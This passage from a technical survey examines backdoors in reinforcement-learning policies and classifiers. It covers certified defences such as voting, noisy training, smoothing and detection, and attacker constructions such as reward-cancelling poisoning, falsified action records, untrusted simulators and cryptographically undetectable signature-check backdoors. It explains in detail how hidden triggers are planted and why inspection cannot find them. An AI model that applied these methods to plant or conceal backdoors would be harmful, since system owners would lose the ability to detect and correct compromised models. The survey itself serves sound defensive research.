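BehaviorGuard compares the policy's action probabilities with their averages in clean runs. After five unusual steps in a row, it replaces the policy's action half the time with the most common action at that point in clean runs. In Breakout, this raised the score under attack from 33 to 518 without reducing the clean score. Yu and colleagues do not give a bound, and they leave to future work attackers who deliberately keep their actions close to normal.

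### Searching for triggers and predicting states

*Plan2Cleanse* searches for sequences of an opponent's actions that give the agent a low return, and then plans the agent's actions to avoid the damage. It treats any such sequence as a trigger, whether or not the attacker planted it. The search does not require a subspace, but failing to find a trigger does not prove that none exists.

One earlier defence has a bound on return but doesn't use a subspace. In *Recover Triggered States*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 50,000 clean steps to predict each state from the previous state and action. If the observation is too far from the prediction, the policy receives the prediction instead.

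They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, showing the trigger on two consecutive steps out of every twenty. The attack reduced the score of their better-trained agent from 2,994 to 64, and the defence raised it to 3,085. They did not test longer attacks, in which each prediction would have to build on earlier ones.

The bound by Chen and colleagues limits the loss to a constant times the largest change in action probabilities between the true state and the predicted one, much like the bound by Zhang and colleagues for adversarial perturbations. To use it, the owner would have to know this change at the worst state, but Chen and colleagues measured only averages. Their agent also chooses one exact action in each state, so switching to even a slightly different action counts as a complete change in the probabilities. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for the agent they tested,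 although the defence protected it well.

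## Guarantees that count poisoned examples

An owner who trains a policy on outside data can assume that the attacker altered only a limited number of training examples. The owner then needs no assumption about the trigger, which can have any size, direction or location and can even be the missing tile in Breakout that defeated the projection defence. The guarantee comes from the training method, so the owner has to control the training run.

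### One poisoned example, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's contents, so adding or removing one example changes only one part. If training is also deterministic, at most one classifier changes, so at most one vote changes.

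A policy's training examples are trajectories, each a record of the states, actions and rewards in one episode. Suppose that 50 driving policies, trained on separate parts of the data, vote on an action, with 32 votes for braking, 14 for steering left and 4 for accelerating. The attacker does the most damage by changing a vote for braking into a vote for steering left, which narrows the gap by two. After eight such changes, braking still wins by 24 to 22. A ninth ties the vote at 23. Braking is therefore safe against eight poisoned trajectories, or nine if ties go to braking.

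The vote is safe against eight added or removed trajectories, but only four replaced ones. A replacement counts as two changes because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows the assignment rule and aims poisoned trajectories at chosen parts.

The owner can count the votes on any observation, with or without a trigger. If the lead is large enough, the policies would have chosen the same action after training on clean data. That action can still be wrong, because a trigger might also fool policies trained on clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting protects against a backdoor if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data.

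The certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts, and more parts leave less data for each model. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. If an accurate model needs n examples, a dataset of N examples provides about N/n parts, and voting tolerates at most about N/(2n) changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that no defence can beat this limit by more than a constant factor. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates within that limit by using each example to train several models.

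### Voting policies

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends voting to offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from recorded trajectories without acting in the environment. It certifies individual actions using the count above and proves that the count is exact, in the sense that for some training algorithm one more change would alter the action.

Votes can be close when the choice of action matters most, for example when the ball nears the paddle. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried adding up votes over the last few states, which helps if the same action is right in neighbouring states. In their example, six policies split three to three on the current state, so a single poisoned trajectory could change the action. Over the last seven states, the same policies voted 36 to 6. Each poisoned trajectory can change at most one policy's seven votes, which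 narrows the gap of 30 by at most 14, so two poisoned trajectories cannot change the action.

Another version chooses the number of past states at each step to maximize the average lead. In the same example, it survives only one poisoned trajectory. With two, the attacker can create a 5–1 majority for the other action on the current state. This version then ignores the earlier states because their average lead is smaller.

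Wu and colleagues bound the total reward by searching a tree of possible games. For a given number of changes, the search follows every action that an attacker could force in each state. In the driving example, steering left becomes possible after 9 or 10 changes and accelerating after 14 or 15, depending on the tie rule. The bound is the lowest total reward on any branch. It may be lower than the true worst case because the search lets the attacker poison different parts for different states, while in reality the same parts stay poisoned throughout.

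The search requires an environment without randomness, and its tree grows so fast that the experiments stopped after 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. By then, unpoisoned policies had earned only 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout. The bound also holds only if observations after training are clean, whereas a backdoor causes harm when an observation contains the trigger. Only the certificates for single actions apply directly to a triggered observation.

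The table gives results for 50 policies trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Highway is a driving simulation. "Window" means counting the policies' votes on the last four states.

| | Score, one ordinary policy | Score, voting | Score, voting with window | Average changes tolerated, voting | Average changes tolerated, with window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
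| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

In Freeway, the agent crosses a road and moves forward most of the time, so the policies usually agree. The right action changes much more often in the other two environments, where counting old votes cuts the score sharply and does not improve the certificates. (Breakout scores varied so much between runs that the ordinary policy's average is a rough figure.)

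With 50 parts, no action can tolerate more than 25 changes, about 0.01% of the 209,049 trajectories recorded for Breakout. Kiourti and colleagues used 20,000 poisoned states. Even at 1,000 states per trajectory, these would fill 20 trajectories, about ten times as many as the average Breakout action tolerates.

### Training with noise

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate parts with differential privacy. This property, developed to protect personal data, limits how much any one record can affect the result of a randomized computation. At each training step, the algorithm caps every example's influence on the weights and then adds Gaussian noise. In the simplest version of differential privacy, changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, and changing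 r examples multiplies it by at most e^(rε).

If returns cannot be negative, the same factor limits the loss of average return:

average return after r changes ≥ e^(−rε) × average return without them.

With ε = 0.01 and a clean return of 80, the guaranteed average return is 48.5 after 50 changes and 10.8 after 200. The bound works in random environments and with continuous actions, where the tree search does not. But the average covers the randomness of both training and the environment, so the bound does not apply to a single policy that an owner trains and deploys.

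Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies per setting and counted either altered trajectories or single altered steps. In Freeway, an average action tolerated 58.7 altered trajectories, compared with 10.1 for voting, and the clean scores were similar (16.6 against 16.4). In Breakout the gain was small, 7.6 against 6.6. Training with noise reduced the clean score from 20.1 to 16.6 in Freeway and from 385 to 321 in Breakout. These guarantees were calculated with Rényi differential privacy, which closely tracks the effect of many noisy steps. With the same noise in Freeway, the average guarantee was only 0.7 trajectories under the more common accounting method.

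Their most striking comparison is misleading because it uses percentages of datasets of very different sizes. They report that the Freeway return stays above half its clean value with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, against 0.008% for voting, which is a ratio of about nine hundred. But their dataset had 976 trajectories and Wu and colleagues' had 121,892, so the percentages correspond to about 70 and 10 trajectories, a ratio of seven.

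They also attacked HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, by reversing every reward in a tenth of the trajectories. The average return fell from 87.0 to 68.5, well above the certified minimum of 48.8. The certificate's stated 99.9% confidence may be too high, because its formula assumes 500 independent games, but the researchers played ten games with each of 50 policies.

Like the tree search, these experiments measured return without triggers. The inequality also holds for any trigger fixed in advance, if both returns are measured with that trigger present. But an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the return on the right-hand side, and an honest policy might also do badly when the trigger is present.

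*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines which environments are hard to poison. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, it gives a test for whether an attacker can enforce a chosen policy while the total change to rewards grows more slowly than training time. The test predicted the success of attacks on more realistic environments, but it does not certify a policy against a given number of altered examples.

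### Smoothing the training set

Randomized smoothing usually adds noise to a trained model's inputs, but it can also add noise to the training data. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) treats a classifier as a function of two inputs, the image to classify and the whole training set. Its general theorem allows noise on both and covers an attacker who changes either or both. The proof is the same as for ordinary smoothing, applied to the image and training set together.

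For backdoors, they certify only against changes to the training set. They make many noisy copies of it, train a model on each and let the models vote. Each model also adds its own fixed noise to every test image, so that test images resemble the noisy ones it was trained on. The proof treats this noise as part of the model, and it raises the certified accuracy considerably. Let δᵢ be the pattern that the attacker added to training image i, p_A the winning label's share of the vote and p_B the runner-up's. The patterns cannot change the result if

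√(Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.64, so the guarantee covers a pattern of size 0.1 in up to 41 training images. The tolerated size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of poisoned images, just as a smoothed policy's tolerance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of triggered steps.

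The certificate therefore limits the size of the trigger as well as the number of poisoned examples. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the budget at σ = 0.5 is about 1.2, while the 3-by-3-pixel Atari patch can change a single image by 3. The guarantee also compares the result with training on the same images with the pattern removed but any false labels kept, so it does not cover damage from the labels.

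Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. To limit the computation, they started from pretrained networks and used only 0.1% of the training data for the first two, about 50 images for CIFAR-10. With a one-pixel trigger of size 0.1, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.9% to 56.7%. Among triggered images that fooled an ordinary model, the smoothed models labelled 42.9% correctly and certified 24.5%. On MNIST, a method that clusters activations and deletes suspicious training images labelled 64.3% correctly, compared with 41.2% for smoothing, but it has no guarantee. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), an independent attempt from the same year, also found that added noise was of limited effectiveness.

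*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines protection at both stages in one certificate. For example, it adds noise to the inputs of voting classifiers so that the guarantee covers the trigger's direct effect as well as the poisoned data. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) also addresses backdoor poisoning, using f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ.

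### A guaranteed alarm

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) tests a classifier after training and assumes that the attacker had complete control of the training. For each class, the detector takes one input that the classifier assigns to that class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of it and records the share of copies that receive each label. It then averages each label's share over all the inputs and takes the largest average. If the noise changes no labels in a ten-class model, the result is 0.1. If a backdoor makes the classifier assign 30% of the noisy copies of the other nine inputs to the target class, the result rises to (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 0.37.

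To set the threshold s, the owner trains up to 100 classifiers on a small clean dataset and computes the same number for each. The detector raises an alarm if the suspect's value exceeds at least 95 of the 100. Suppose that the trigger moves each chosen input by at most Δ, and that noisy copies of the triggered inputs receive the target label with probability at least π. The alarm is then certain if

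Δ < σ[Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)].

With σ = 1, π = 0.9 and s = 0.3, this covers triggers up to size 1.8. Small triggers are covered because removing one shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so many still receive the target label. If there is no alarm, the owner can rule out every trigger that meets the condition, subject to sampling error in the noisy estimates.

Xiang and colleagues planted 50 random triggers of size up to 0.75 for each of four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covered 98% of the backdoors, and the detector flagged 6% of clean models. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, the guarantee covered 40% of the backdoors and the detector caught 72%. The guarantee is much weaker for the larger BadNets squares. On CIFAR-10, it covered 25% of them, with the detector at a setting that caught 75% but also flagged 25% of clean models.

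The detector misses WaNet's subtle warping because noise destroys the trigger. For the same reason, randomized smoothing of the inputs disabled the attack on two datasets with little loss of accuracy. Xiang and colleagues hope that detection and robust training will together cover every attack, since a trigger would be either strong enough to detect or weak enough to disable. Neither guarantee currently covers a large trigger that resists noise.

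### Who controls the training

The certificates differ most in what they leave to the attacker.

| | Limits on the attacker | Models the owner trains | Example of clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Number of altered trajectories | 50 | Breakout: 97.6 → 60.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Number of altered trajectories or steps | 50 | Breakout: 385 → 321 |
| Weber and colleagues | Number and size of patterns in the training data | 200 or 1,000 | CIFAR-10: 59.9% → 56.7% |
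| Xiang and colleagues | One small trigger that resists noise, one target class | 10 to 100, each on a small dataset | Unchanged |

None of these guarantees covers a policy downloaded from an untrusted trainer, because they require the owner to run the training algorithm. Wu and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails if an attacker modifies that algorithm. Downloading 50 policies and combining their outputs by vote would not help, since a supplier who controls the training can plant the same backdoor in all 50. The supplier could also skip the noise that differential privacy requires, and the owner could not confirm from the finished weights that it had been added.

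The alarm works on finished models, but only on classifiers. A backdoored policy may respond to its trigger with a sequence of different actions, so there may be no single target for the detector to find. A policy without a backdoor could also favour one action when its observations are noisy, such as moving forward in Freeway, which could cause a false alarm. Even a correct alarm condition for policies would concern individual actions, and the owner would still need a bound on how much undetected triggers could reduce the policy's return.

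## What attackers can guarantee about a backdoored policy

Researchers have also proved theorems about the backdoored policies that an attacker can produce by compromising a training run. The attacker wants the trained policy to take a chosen target action, a⁺, whenever the trigger is present, and to match the return of an honestly trained policy in clean states.

### The original process and the poisoned one

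Let M be the decision process the owner intends to train on, and M′ the one the attacker's changes create. M′ contains every state s of M and a triggered copy s⁺ of each. At each step, the agent moves to the triggered copy of its next state with probability β, the poisoning rate, and to the clean state otherwise. The attacker alters rewards or transitions so that every optimal policy of M′ takes a⁺ in triggered states and is also optimal in M. If training finds an optimal policy of M′, the attacker achieves both aims.

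The proofs assume that triggered states never occur in clean operation and that each one comes from a single clean state. They do not limit the trigger's size or direction, so the trigger can lie inside the safe subspace that the projection defence keeps.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that no fixed pair of rewards for a⁺ and the other actions, such as Kiourti and colleagues' +1 and −1, works in every process. For example, suppose that from a start state the honest action earns nothing immediately and then 1 on every later step, while a⁺ ends the game with nothing. With γ = 0.99, the honest action is worth 99. If the attacker applies the +1 and −1 rewards in the triggered start state, a⁺ is worth 1 and the honest action 98, so an optimal policy ignores the trigger. Larger rewards can spoil the other aim, because the agent may take a longer route to meet more triggers.

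### Rewards that cancel the future

In *SleeperNets*, the attacker can read each finished episode and change its observations and rewards before the agent learns from it. In a triggered state, the attacker sets the reward to

(1 if the action is a⁺, otherwise 0) − γV(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of the next state under the current policy. The agent's later rewards are worth γV(s′) on average, so they cancel the subtracted term. This leaves a⁺ with a value of exactly 1 and every other action with a value of 0. In the example, the honest action receives a reward of −99 and then earns 99.

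The attacker also corrects the reward on the step that leads into a triggered state, adding γ times the clean state's value minus the triggered copy's value. As a result, every policy has the same value in clean states under M′ as under M, so the same policies are optimal there.

These rewards change with the policy, so M′ is not an ordinary decision process, but exact policy iteration still reaches the attacker's goal. This standard method computes the value of every action, then switches to the best one in each state. In M′, it chooses a⁺ in all triggered states after one round, and in clean states it makes the same choices as in M.

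With the correction, the agent's actions in triggered states don't affect its return from a clean start, so a method that compared policies only by that return would not favor policies that choose a⁺ in those states. Standard algorithms can learn a⁺ because they evaluate each action by the rewards that follow it.

In practice, the attacker estimates V from the remaining rewards in the recorded episode. Rathbun and colleagues tested this in six environments, including driving, stock trading and Atari games. The policies took the target action 100% of the time when the trigger was present, and their clean return was at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's. In Highway Merge, a driving simulation, clean return was 99.0%. A version of Kiourti and colleagues' attack succeeded 57.2% of the time in the same simulation, with a clean return of 91.4%.

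Another Highway Merge test gives the theory less support. The proof depends on the term −γV(s′), but the attack still reached 100% success without it, using fixed rewards of up to ±40.

### Rewards within the normal range

A reward of −99 is easy to notice if honest rewards lie between 0 and 1, and many training programs clip rewards to such a range. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) therefore requires altered rewards to stay within the normal range. In the example, a⁺ is then worth at most 1 and the honest action at least 99, so changing rewards alone cannot make a⁺ the better choice.

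Their attacker also changes what a⁺ appears to lead to. In M′, an agent that takes a⁺ in a triggered state moves as if it had taken the best action. The agent may also receive a bonus. The attacker subtracts the discounted bonus from the previous step's reward to keep clean values unchanged. A real attacker cannot change what happened in the game, but can falsify the stored record of which action the agent took.

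They prove that a⁺ is a best action in every triggered state. They also claim to prove that a policy is optimal in the clean states of M′ if and only if it is optimal in M. The "if" part is wrong as stated, because a policy can be optimal in M and still respond to the trigger with a harmful action other than a⁺, which lowers its return in M′. The attacker needs only the "only if" part, that a policy optimal in the clean states of M′ is also optimal in M.

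A more serious gap is that a⁺ may not be the only best action. The bonus cannot exceed what the attacker can take back from the previous reward. In the example, if the previous reward was 1, a⁺ is worth 100 in the triggered state and the honest action 99. If the previous reward was 0, the attacker cannot add a bonus, and cannot reduce the honest action's reward because it is already too low. Both actions are then worth 99, so an optimal policy may ignore the trigger. Such ties can be common in games where most rewards are zero.

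The practical attack breaks these ties by always recording the highest reward for a⁺ and the lowest for other actions. But it cannot always make the full correction to the previous reward, so the proof that clean return is unchanged no longer applies exactly.

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack in seven environments at two poisoning rates. At the higher rate, it succeeded 100% of the time in five environments, 93% in a network-defence task called CAGE-2, and 62% in Highway Merge, even though 10% of the steps in Highway Merge were poisoned. Under the same reward limits, the *SleeperNets* attack succeeded 1.5% of the time in Highway Merge. When the researchers stopped falsifying actions in CAGE-2, the success rate fell below 5%, which supports the theoretical claim that falsifying actions is the essential step.

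They also tested the projection defence on the Atari game Q*bert. It reduced the success of an ordinary trigger to 18% while keeping the return high. They then trained a backdoor to respond to the part of the trigger that survived projection, and no choice of subspace both stopped the attack and preserved the return. The defence's performance bound does not cover such triggers, so this result is consistent with it.

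### A simulator that leaves rewards alone

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, published in February 2026, the attacker supplies the simulator but does not see or change the rewards, which the owner's code computes. If the agent does not take a⁺ in a triggered state, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. If the agent takes a⁺, the game continues from the clean state as if there had been no trigger.

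By the theorems, every optimal policy of M′ takes a⁺ in all triggered states and is optimal in M. For continuous actions, such as wheel speeds, the agent only has to come within a set distance of a⁺. The proof first shows that no policy can earn more in M′ than the best policy earns in M. A policy that takes a⁺ in triggered states and otherwise acts optimally reaches this maximum. A policy that ignores the trigger must sometimes act at random, so it earns less.

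This argument assumes that random actions lower the return. Formally, if a policy does no better than random in some state, another policy must have a strictly higher return from every state. The researchers call this assumption fairly weak, but it fails in many games where progress is irreversible. If a policy acts randomly only on the first level, improving it there cannot raise the return from the second level.

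They point out that a weaker condition is enough. The agent must be able to reach a state where random actions significantly hurt its performance, and it must get there while the simulator is still choosing actions at random. This random phase can last any number of steps in the theoretical process, but it lasted eight in the Atari tests.

The practical simulator also uses one step to return the clean state after a⁺. If that step earns nothing, the delay reduces the future return by 1% at γ = 0.99, and the random actions must reduce it by more than that.

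The table compares the three attacks on Atari games, with the two earlier ones allowed full access to rewards. Each cell gives the clean score, followed by the attack success rate.

| | Q*bert | Frogger | Pacman | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 17,322 | 380 | 629 | 477 |
| *SleeperNets* | 17,194; 100% | 477; 100% | 525; 100% | 490; 100% |
| Adversarial inception | 17,749; 100% | 438; 99.2% | 457; 100% | 456; 100% |
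| Untrusted simulator | 18,052; 99.3% | 480; 99.9% | 592; 99.4% | 466; 97.6% |

The researchers also transferred two policies from the untrusted simulator to real robots. One policy was supposed to make its robot wait for another robot before crossing an intersection. When the researchers hung a foam plus sign in front of the first robot's camera, that robot drove on and crashed. The attack had succeeded 92.3% of the time in simulation, but the researchers report only example runs for the real robots.

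### Altered and combined policies

An attacker who edits a finished policy does not need a poisoned training process. In July 2025, Vyas and colleagues published a bound on how much the weight edits in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* can change the clean return. The neurons that carry the backdoor stay inactive on clean inputs, so the altered policy behaves like the original policy π with those neurons removed. Calling this pruned policy π_p, they state that

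|V(π) − V(π_p)| ≤ 2r_max [γδ/(1−γ)² + B/(σ(1−γ))],

where r_max is the largest reward. The term with δ measures how much the two policies' next states can differ in distribution at each step, a difference that builds up over time. The term with B measures the direct effect on actions. B is the most that the removed weights can shift the average action, and σ is the standard deviation of the policy's random choice around that average.

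Both terms in fact depend on the weights. The environment is the same for both policies, so their next states differ only because their actions do, and δ is at most B/(2σ). Substituting this limit and estimating the direct effect slightly more tightly gives a bound of r_max B/(σ(1−γ)²). If r_max = 1 and B/σ = 0.01, the bound is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, where the return cannot exceed 100 anyway.

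The proof also does not quite match the attack. It calculates B for a network that ignores one input, while the attack takes over one neuron in each layer, which usually combines many inputs. The theorem assumes continuous actions and a network with one hidden layer, whereas the experiments used Atari games. The altered policies kept 85 to 100% of their clean performance in six games, and the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, but the theorem does not explain these results.

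In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024) consider agents that average their policies. Each malicious agent contributes a policy with one part of the backdoor. Gao, Zou and colleagues reuse Bharti and colleagues' assumption that triggers lie outside the safe subspace, and prove that the averaged policy's action probabilities are within 2LB of the intended backdoored policy's. Here L is the Lipschitz constant and B is an upper limit on the average length of an observation. This guarantees little, because if clean observations obey the same limit, a policy that ignored the trigger would also satisfy the bound.

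### Why clean tests cannot bound triggered return

Suppose two policies act identically in every clean state, but only one takes a⁺ in triggered states. Clean episodes then have the same probability distribution under both policies, so an owner can't tell which policy they have from any number of clean episodes. In the small example, both policies have a clean return of 99. With the trigger present at the start, one still has a return of 99 and the other has a return of 0. A lower bound on the return with the trigger present, if based only on clean episodes, must hold for both policies, so it can't be higher than 0.

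An owner who wants a better bound needs to get more information or change the policy. The owner could use a Lipschitz constant, but the resulting bound is uninformative for a policy that switches completely to a⁺. Inspecting the weights may reveal more, although cryptographic methods can hide some backdoors even from an owner who inspects them.

The attackers' theorems guarantee which action the policy takes, but that action may be harmless. Standing still for a few steps in Breakout often does no harm, while moving backwards at the wrong moment in Frogger can end the game. By the performance difference lemma, the damage depends on how much worse the guaranteed action a⁺ is than the clean action in the states where the attacker shows the trigger.

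### When training stops short of the optimum

All three results on poisoned training apply to optimal policies of M′, but a policy can be nearly optimal without responding to the trigger. Suppose triggers appear on 0.3% of steps in the untrusted simulator, γ = 0.99, and ignoring a trigger lowers the return by 1 before discounting. The discounted number of triggers is about 0.003 × 100 = 0.3, so ignoring all of them lowers the return by about 0.3. If the best return is 100, a policy could ignore every trigger and still achieve 99.7% of it.

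In theory, even a short random phase makes a⁺ optimal if random actions greatly reduce the return. But in experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the attack succeeded only 25–40% of the time with a phase of one or two steps. Making the phase 16 times as long raised success to 86–98%. At the highest poisoning rate, however, the longer phase also reduced the average clean return to 1,408, compared with 2,085 for unpoisoned agents.

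The training algorithm also affected the attack's success. The Atari results in the table come from PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly. When the researchers used DQN in Breakout at the same poisoning rate, the simulator attack's success fell from 97.6% to 74.1%.

The proofs treat a policy as a table in which each state's action can change independently. A neural network uses the same weights for clean and triggered states, so learning a⁺ in triggered states can change its actions in clean ones. The network also needs enough capacity to represent both behaviours, as in Manoj and Blum's theory of backdoored classifiers.

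Training may not find an optimal policy, even without poisoning. In Frogger, agents trained in the untrusted simulator averaged a clean score of 480, compared with 380 for unpoisoned agents. Scores varied widely, but the two groups would have had equal expected clean returns if both had been optimal.

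## Backdoors that cannot be detected, and those that can be learned

An owner cannot tell from clean episodes how much a trigger could reduce the policy's return, so they might inspect its weights instead. Cryptography limits what any inspection can find in a reasonable time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began this line of work with proofs about classifiers. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm plants a backdoor and then sells applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the loan amount.

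### Two kinds of undetectability

The customer and the firm agree on an honest training algorithm. The firm secretly runs a different one, which outputs a classifier and a secret key. The firm can use the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier gives the opposite label.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the firm's classifiers from honestly trained ones. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter, such as the length of the key. It fails to tell the classifiers apart if its chance of answering "backdoored" differs between the two kinds by an amount that shrinks faster than any inverse power of the parameter.

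A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can detect it by submitting inputs and reading the labels, and white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can detect it even when given every weight of the network.

### A digital signature as the trigger

In a digital signature scheme, anyone with the public key can check the signature on a message, but only the holder of the secret key can efficiently produce a valid one.

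The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. The backdoored classifier checks whether the signature is valid. If it is, the classifier outputs the label given by a certain bit of the message. Otherwise it outputs the original classifier's label. With a signature of k bits, the attacker has to change at most k + 1 bits of an input to choose its label.

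Anyone who found an input on which the two classifiers differ would have forged a signature. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable, whatever the training algorithm, as long as secure signature schemes exist. Such schemes require only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Seeing many triggered inputs also doesn't help an outsider make a new one.

An owner who reads the weights may well notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. The owner still can't produce a trigger, but can run the same check on every input and reject those with a valid signature.

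Fine-tuning is unlikely to remove the backdoor. The check fails on every ordinary input, so training on ordinary data usually leaves the check's weights unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. However, an owner might become suspicious if fine-tuning never changed any weights.

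### A double of a robust model

Suppose honest training always produces classifiers with no adversarial examples within distance r, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor that changes inputs by less than r. The backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example at every input, yet no efficient algorithm can tell it from a robust one.

Undetectable backdoors limit robustness certificates. Suppose an efficient program inspects a classifier and either certifies it as robust at radius r or gives no answer. If the program never issues a false certificate, it certifies no backdoored classifier. If it also certified 90% of the honest ones, anyone could use its output to distinguish the two kinds, which would contradict undetectability. The program must therefore give no answer for almost every honest classifier, even though all of them are robust.

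By the same reasoning, the limit on clean tests of a policy also applies to efficient inspections of its weights. If the backdoor is undetectable, an efficient program that outputs only valid lower bounds on the triggered return can almost never give an honest policy a bound higher than the return a backdoored policy would earn when triggered.

A method that uses the network's weights certified Weng and colleagues' handwritten-digit network as correct on 84.1% of test images. If an attacker planted a backdoor that worked on every image through changes within the certified limit, this share would fall to zero. An efficient inspection would therefore reveal any such backdoor in a network trained this way.

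Randomized smoothing is consistent with the black-box result, even though it needs only queries to produce its certificates, because those certificates cover a new classifier that the owner creates by adding noise. If a supplier delivers a classifier that it says is already smoothed, the supplier could have attached a signature check after the smoothing, and no efficient set of queries would reveal the check.

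### How small the planted change is

Geometry makes some adversarial examples unavoidable. If a classifier gives each of two labels to half of all n-bit strings, then for either label, at least 99% of the strings are within about 1.16√n bit flips of a string with that label. For n = 10,000, that is about 116 flips. The distance is largest for a classifier that reports whether most of the bits are 1.

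Goldwasser and colleagues compare this general limit, which grows as √n, with the number of changes their backdoor needs, which can grow as slowly as any small positive power of n. The backdoor needs fewer changes only when the input is very long. For example, a 2,048-bit signature may require 2,049 changes, which is fewer than 1.16√n only if the input has more than about three million bits.

The √n limit also assumes uniformly random inputs. Real images occupy a tiny part of the input space, and a classifier could in principle be robust on all of them. The signature backdoor, by contrast, works on every input, however the data are distributed.

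### Random features with a secret direction

Goldwasser and colleagues' main white-box construction uses a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a feature cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g is a vector of n independent standard normal numbers and b is a random shift. Training leaves g and b unchanged and fits only a linear classifier on these features.

The attacker picks a secret vector s and draws every g so that g·s is extremely close to a whole number plus ½. If g·s = 3.5, for example, adding s to the input increases the angle inside the cosine by 7π, which reverses the feature's sign. Adding s reverses every other feature's sign in the same way, so the label flips.

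Telling these vectors from truly normal ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The inspector may see all the weights and training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data. But this backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can subtract the original from the triggered version to get s.

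Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out the more serious weakness that an attacker without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples in this construction. The 2022 paper did not analyze how well such an attacker could do. A likely reason for the weakness is that an honest network's output can change completely over a distance much shorter than the key s. Two inputs only 0.5 apart have almost unrelated features, with a correlation of exp(−2π² × 0.25), or less than 1%, while s has a length of at least 2.

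The criticism also affects what this construction implies for certificates. If an efficient search finds small adversarial examples in the backdoored networks, it must also find them in the honest ones, since otherwise the search could be used to tell the two apart. The honest networks are therefore not robust at this distance, and an honest certificate would fail on them too. The black-box argument avoids this problem because an attacker can attach a signature check to any robust classifier.

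Later work extends white-box backdoors to deeper networks and language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this work relies on program obfuscation that is far from practical and requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits.

### Planted collisions

Bogdanov and colleagues study invariance-based adversarial examples, which are pairs of different inputs to which a network gives unusually similar outputs. These are the opposite of ordinary adversarial examples, and they matter for systems that compare outputs, such as a face-recognition program that treats two photographs as the same person if their outputs are close.

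Their theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a fixed matrix A of normal random numbers and returns a shorter list of m numbers.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker chooses a random vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws each row of A from the normal distribution, on the condition that the row's product with z is at most about √n/2^(n/m). Since Az is almost zero, the first layer's outputs for x and x + z are almost the same for every input x, and the remaining layers can't make the difference large.

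The altered matrix differs slightly in distribution from an honest one, because the procedure is more likely to produce matrices with many suitable vectors z. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of such vectors varies little between matrices, so no test, even with unlimited computing time, can distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones with an advantage of more than order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors.

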